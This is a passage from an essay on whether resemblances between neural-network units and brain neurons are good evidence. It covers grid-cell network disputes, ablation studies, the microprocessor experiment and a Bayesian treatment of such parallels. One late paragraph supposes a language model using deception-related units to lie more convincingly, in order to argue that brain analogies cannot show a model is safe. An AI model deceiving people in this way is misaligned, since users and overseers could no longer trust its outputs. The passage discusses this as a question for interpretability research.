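The most informative case began with a kind of unit that nobody had expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in one layer of InceptionV1 that respond when one side of a small patch of an image has fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency). One would respond, for example, to a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background.

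Besides the units' preferences, the researchers examined the weights from earlier layers and found two groups of inputs, one for fine detail and one for coarse. On one side of the patch, each detector has positive weights from one group and negative weights from the other. On the opposite side, the signs are reversed. The researchers also examined the outgoing weights and found that, of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. This makes sense because a change from sharp to blurred often marks the edge of an object. Similar units appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always about 30% of the way through the network.

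The article ended with a guess that natural vision might use the same cue. A year later, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2022) presented early results on which changes to an image leave a mouse neuron's response unchanged. The researchers recorded many neurons, trained a model to predict their responses, used the model to generate varied images that should all excite the same neuron, and showed those images to living mice. The full study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), reports neurons whose receptive field, the part of the picture they respond to, has two halves. One half responds best to a fine texture, whatever the texture's exact position, and the other to a fixed coarse pattern. In a statement from the University of Göttingen, Andreas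 Tolias, one of the researchers, said that such neurons carry the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background.

Here the network came first, so nobody could have chosen its design to reproduce the neurons. This makes the match better evidence for a common cause than the edge detectors are. However, the guess was too vague to specify a species, a brain area or how many neurons would count as a success, and the mouse experiment was a general search for invariance rather than a test of the guess. The match is also inexact, because the network's coarse inputs respond to low frequencies at almost any angle, while the coarse half of the mouse neurons' receptive field prefers one fixed pattern. The inference also ran from network to brain. It supports the idea that the two often converge, but a researcher inferring from brain to network also needs to know how often they fail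 to converge.

### The dispute over grid cells

The best-documented failures of this kind of evidence involve grid cells. These neurons lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and each fires when an animal reaches any of a set of points arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. They come in groups called modules, and the spacing between the points differs from module to module. Grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment in which removing a receptor from this part of the brain disrupted grid cells but not other cells that respond to location, and the animals became worse at path integration.

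From 2018, several groups trained networks on path integration and reported grid-like units. One early paper said that these units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Li, Deng and Wang (2020) titled their paper *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, but its abstract says that the cells appear "under a proper setting of training parameters".

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how much the settings matter. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a position in a simulated room 2.2 metres wide, given only the starting point and the velocity at each moment. Most learned to do this with an error below 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units. The test for grid-like units was generous, since a network passed if even one unit had a sufficiently grid-like map, and the researchers concentrated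 on settings that had worked for others.

The form of the network's output determined whether grids developed. They did not develop in networks that output coordinates, or in networks that output position through a set of simulated place cells, each with a simple bump of activity around one spot. Grids appeared when each bump also had a ring of inhibition around it, but only for certain sizes and strengths.

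A calculation along one dimension shows why the ring matters. Any pattern of activity is a sum of waves, and the strength of the wave with frequency *k* in a bump minus a wider bump is

strength = *a* × *s* × exp(−*s*²*k*²/2) − *b* × *t* × exp(−*t*²*k*²/2)

Here *a* and *s* are the height and width of the central bump, and *b* and *t* those of the inhibition. Without inhibition (*b* = 0), the strongest component is *k* = 0, a constant level. With *a* = 4, *s* = 1, *b* = 1 and *t* = 2, the strength is 2.0 at *k* = 0 but 2.4 at *k* = 0.68, a wave that repeats about every 9 units of distance. The target's strongest component therefore has a regular spacing, which the network learns. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the width of the target bumps set the spacing of the grids. When they gave the simulated place cells varied sizes and several bumps each, as real ones have, the networks still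 tracked position but had no grids.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, defend the original result. Their theory explains when path-integrating networks develop triangular grids, and they emphasise that units, like neurons, cannot have negative activity. In a separate response, they argued that the theory already covered Schaeffer and colleagues' findings, and released code in which simple bumps did produce regular patterns. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that these patterns were square and came from a more elaborate network, which disabled half of the relevant units at random during training. Disabling fewer units, or changing the learning rate or the optimiser, removed the patterns without making the network worse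 at path integration.

Dorrell and Whittington review the dispute and give each side part of the credit. They don't think sensitivity to settings is fatal, because the brain could simply have the right settings. The inhibitory ring is a more serious problem, because it fits recorded place cells less well than a plain bump does. They conclude that grids are the best solution only under a particular combination of demands. Assuming too few units to give every position its own, they find:

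| How the measure of a good code treats position | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells that fire in several places | Several grid modules, as in animals |

With plenty of units, place cells are best in all four cases. This partly supports the idea that shared tasks produce shared specialisation, provided that "task" includes how few neurons are available and how other areas decode their activity. A researcher who knew only that rats have grid cells and that a network does path integration would still have predicted wrongly for most of the 11,000 networks.

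### Grid units that don't do the job

Even when a network develops grid-like units, their resemblance to grid cells can mislead. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained a network of the kind that Sorscher and colleagues had studied to navigate three environments. Some of its 4,096 units had clear triangular maps. The researchers then removed increasing numbers of units, and found that removing the most grid-like ones impaired the network's ability to track its position about as much as removing random ones.

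The network depended instead on 604 units whose joint activity traced out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Most of these units had striped maps rather than triangular ones. When the researchers removed 200 of them, the network lost almost all of its ability to path integrate. Only 56 of the 604 were also among the 604 most grid-like units, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance.

Dorrell and Whittington describe a likely explanation from later work. The network splits movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems, solves each with striped units, and then builds the grid units from the striped ones because the training target requires them. Someone who reasoned from the brain would have identified the right kind of map but been wrong about what the network uses it for. The experiment covers only one family of networks, and others may use their grid units differently.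 *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that path integrates without any grid units, but cautions that this does not rule out a role for grid cells in animals.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that brains are a safer guide to what information a network represents than to how its single units represent it. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs has to represent round red objects somehow, so we can reasonably expect this information in both a brain and a network. How the information is spread over single neurons or units depends on energy, the number of neurons, later uses of the information and evolutionary accident in a brain, and on the training method in a network. They expect single units to match neurons only where the task is demanding enough to outweigh these differences.

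### Matches that get names

The examples that persuaded Olah became examples because they matched neurons in the brain. Researchers name and write about a unit that resembles a famous neuron, but they have no analogy to write about when a unit resembles nothing in the brain, or when they look for a well-known type of neuron in a network and fail to find it. The high-low frequency detectors are a partial exception, since researchers published them before anyone knew of a counterpart in the brain.

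The number of possible comparisons makes this worse. Suppose someone compares 500 types of unit with 200 types of neuron, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking alike by accident. There are 100,000 pairs, so about 10 should match by accident. Finding 10 matches would then be no evidence of a deep connection, although each might look impressive alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues' study is valuable partly because it counts the networks that didn't develop grids. Earlier reports had shown that some networks do, and the study's 11,000 networks showed how rarely this happens. Nobody has a similar count for multimodal units or for the other parallels in Olah's essay, such as the specialised branches he likens to brain regions. Olah's parallels are therefore a good reason to look for more, but they don't show how often to expect one.

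### A test on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists' methods might also lead them to misidentify what a neuron does, in which case a network unit could match a mistaken description. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested some of these methods on a system that engineers understand completely.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They treated the start-up of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". To imitate a lesion, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Of the transistors, 1,560 were necessary for all three games and 186 for only one.

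The transistors that only one game needed carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which that game happened to use at start-up and the others did not. The lesion results accurately showed what each game needed. One transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs and another that only *Space Invaders* needs would even meet the definition of a double dissociation. But it would be a mistake to name a transistor's function after the game and conclude that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

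Other methods also produced results that looked meaningful:

- **Tuning.** Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of brightness of the latest pixel, although none of those that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting it.
- **Rhythms.** Average activity in parts of the chip rose and fell much as brain waves do, as a by-product of the computation.
- **Influence between regions.** A standard statistical method correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers for the processor, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction.
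- **Joint activity.** A search for the main patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip computes.

An obvious objection is that a brain is not a processor. Jonas and Kording agree that neurons are noisier, slower and far more varied than transistors, and that evolution works differently from a design team. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small and has only one type of transistor, and every experiment on it is possible. Their argument is persuasive for methods that make no use of what is special about brains, but less so for lesions, because a brain area is much more likely than a transistor to have a function of its own. The proper comparison for an area might be a whole module of the chip. Jonas and Kording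 accept that damaging larger circuits might reveal a rough division of functions, but they don't count that as understanding.

Another reply is that the experiments were crude, and that a good neuroscientist would choose tasks that isolate one operation instead of comparing whole games. Jonas and Kording concede that lesions would have been much more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation, but say that real brains rarely allow such clean tasks. They also think a better theory would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of methods for studying gene activity in single cells, describes its own field as being in a similar position to neuroscience.

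### Which of these failures carry over to artificial networks

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network, ablate any unit and look up all the data it was trained on. This access removes the errors that missing data causes in neuroscience, but not errors of interpretation. Jonas and Kording had nearly the same access to a microprocessor, and neuroscience's methods still failed to explain how it worked.

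Tuning curves can therefore be just as misleading in a trained network. For example, the grid-like units in Schøyen and colleagues' network have a clear preference but little effect on the task. Ablation has the same limit as lesioning the chip, because it can show that a network needs certain units for arithmetic without showing which operation they perform. Finding a signal in a layer's joint activity also doesn't show that the signal affects the network's output.

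An experimenter can follow up a finding in a network by writing inputs that isolate a single operation, something Jonas and Kording wanted but that is seldom possible in brains. The researchers who studied high-low frequency detectors made artificial pictures that varied only in angle and in the difference between the two frequencies, then traced the weights into and out of the detectors. Their work explains how the detectors work, and the explanation would hold even if mice had nothing similar.

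Jonas and Kording mention a demanding standard for understanding a part of a system, which is being able to replace it with a synthetic version built from its description. Olah says in the interview that researchers have met something like this standard for small pieces of networks by writing the weights by hand. The largest circuit he thought anyone had carefully understood at the time had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. The standard is achievable in networks, but a resemblance to the brain does not help researchers meet it.

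Explanations of a trained network are also harder to check than explanations of the chip. Jonas and Kording could recognise a wrong answer because engineers have a correct description of the chip, but nobody has such a description of a large network. A wrong explanation that seems right because it is familiar from neuroscience can therefore go unnoticed for longer.

### How much a parallel should change a belief

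An example with invented numbers shows how weak and strong evidence differ. The claim is that a network relies on a certain group of units to recognise faces, and a researcher starts out thinking it as likely to be true as false. Suppose that similar units have a known parallel in the brain in 6 of 10 cases where such a claim is true, and in 4 of 10 where it is false. After finding a parallel, the researcher should believe the claim with a probability of

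(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%

Now suppose that ablating the units harms face recognition more than ablating random units does in 9 of 10 true cases and 1 of 10 false ones. The same calculation gives 90%. The starting point matters too:

| Evidence | Belief if it was 50% before | Belief if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| Brain parallel | 60% | 14% |
| Successful ablation | 90% | 50% |
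| Brain parallel, then failed ablation | 14% | 2% |

The last row is like the case of someone who first noticed the grid-like units and then read what happened when they were removed. The grid-like pattern deserves some weight, but the result of removing the units is a direct test and should outweigh it.

Selective reporting makes the parallel weaker evidence. If the researcher compared the units with five separate findings about brains and reported only that at least one matched, then, with the same rates, there would be at least one match in 99% of true cases and 92% of false ones. The report should therefore raise a belief of 50% only to 52%. Five independent parallels would raise it to 88%, but five parallels from convolutional networks trained on photographs may all have the same cause, and would then be little more evidence than one.

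The real rates are unknown and surely vary. A parallel with edge detectors in an early layer deserves more trust than one with grid cells, given the record so far. The ablation rates also apply only to the claim that the network relies on the units. A successful ablation would be much weaker evidence for a claim about how the units recognise faces, as the game-specific transistors show.

### Sound and unsound uses of the analogy

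Knowledge of brains helps researchers decide what to look for in a trained network. Han and colleagues took four domains from research on brains and used ablation to test whether language models are divided along the same lines. A wrong suggestion does little harm in such a study, because the test would expose it. Neuroscience also supplies experimental designs, such as double dissociation, and a long list of mistakes to avoid.

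Artificial networks can also help researchers understand brains. Dorrell and Whittington think the debate over grid cells has nearly settled what those cells are for, because networks let researchers try many hypotheses quickly. They add that any of the many choices in a network's design or training might have caused a match with the brain, and that sorting this out took a decade of intense argument.

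However, a resemblance between a unit and a neuron cannot replace the test. It does not establish a mechanism, since the grid-like units had the right maps but did not play the role those maps suggested. It also does not amount to understanding the unit, because the neuron may itself be poorly understood.

Knowledge of brains is weakest as evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a language model has units that respond to descriptions of deception, much as some area of the human brain does. The units would respond in the same way whether the model used them to recognise a lie in a story, to avoid lying or to lie more convincingly. In the interview, Olah hopes that interpretability could one day show whether a model is being manipulative, even if nobody understands the rest of it. Showing this would require following what the units do inside that model.

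A record of advance predictions could give the analogy more weight. Schaeffer and colleagues point to older, hand-built models of grid cells as the standard, because those models predicted that the relationships between grid cells would stay the same across environments and states such as sleep, and experiments later confirmed it. For trained networks, researchers could write down 80 claims about which units a set of unexamined models relies on, note which claims have a parallel in the brain, and only then run the ablations. They would have to publish every result, including failed claims.

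Suppose 40 of the claims turned out to be true and 40 false. If 36 of the true claims and 4 of the false ones had a brain parallel, a parallel would be as informative as the ablation in the example, and researchers could reasonably rely on it where ablation is impractical. If 24 of the true claims and 16 of the false ones had a parallel, finding one would raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 60%, which is enough to decide which experiment to run first.
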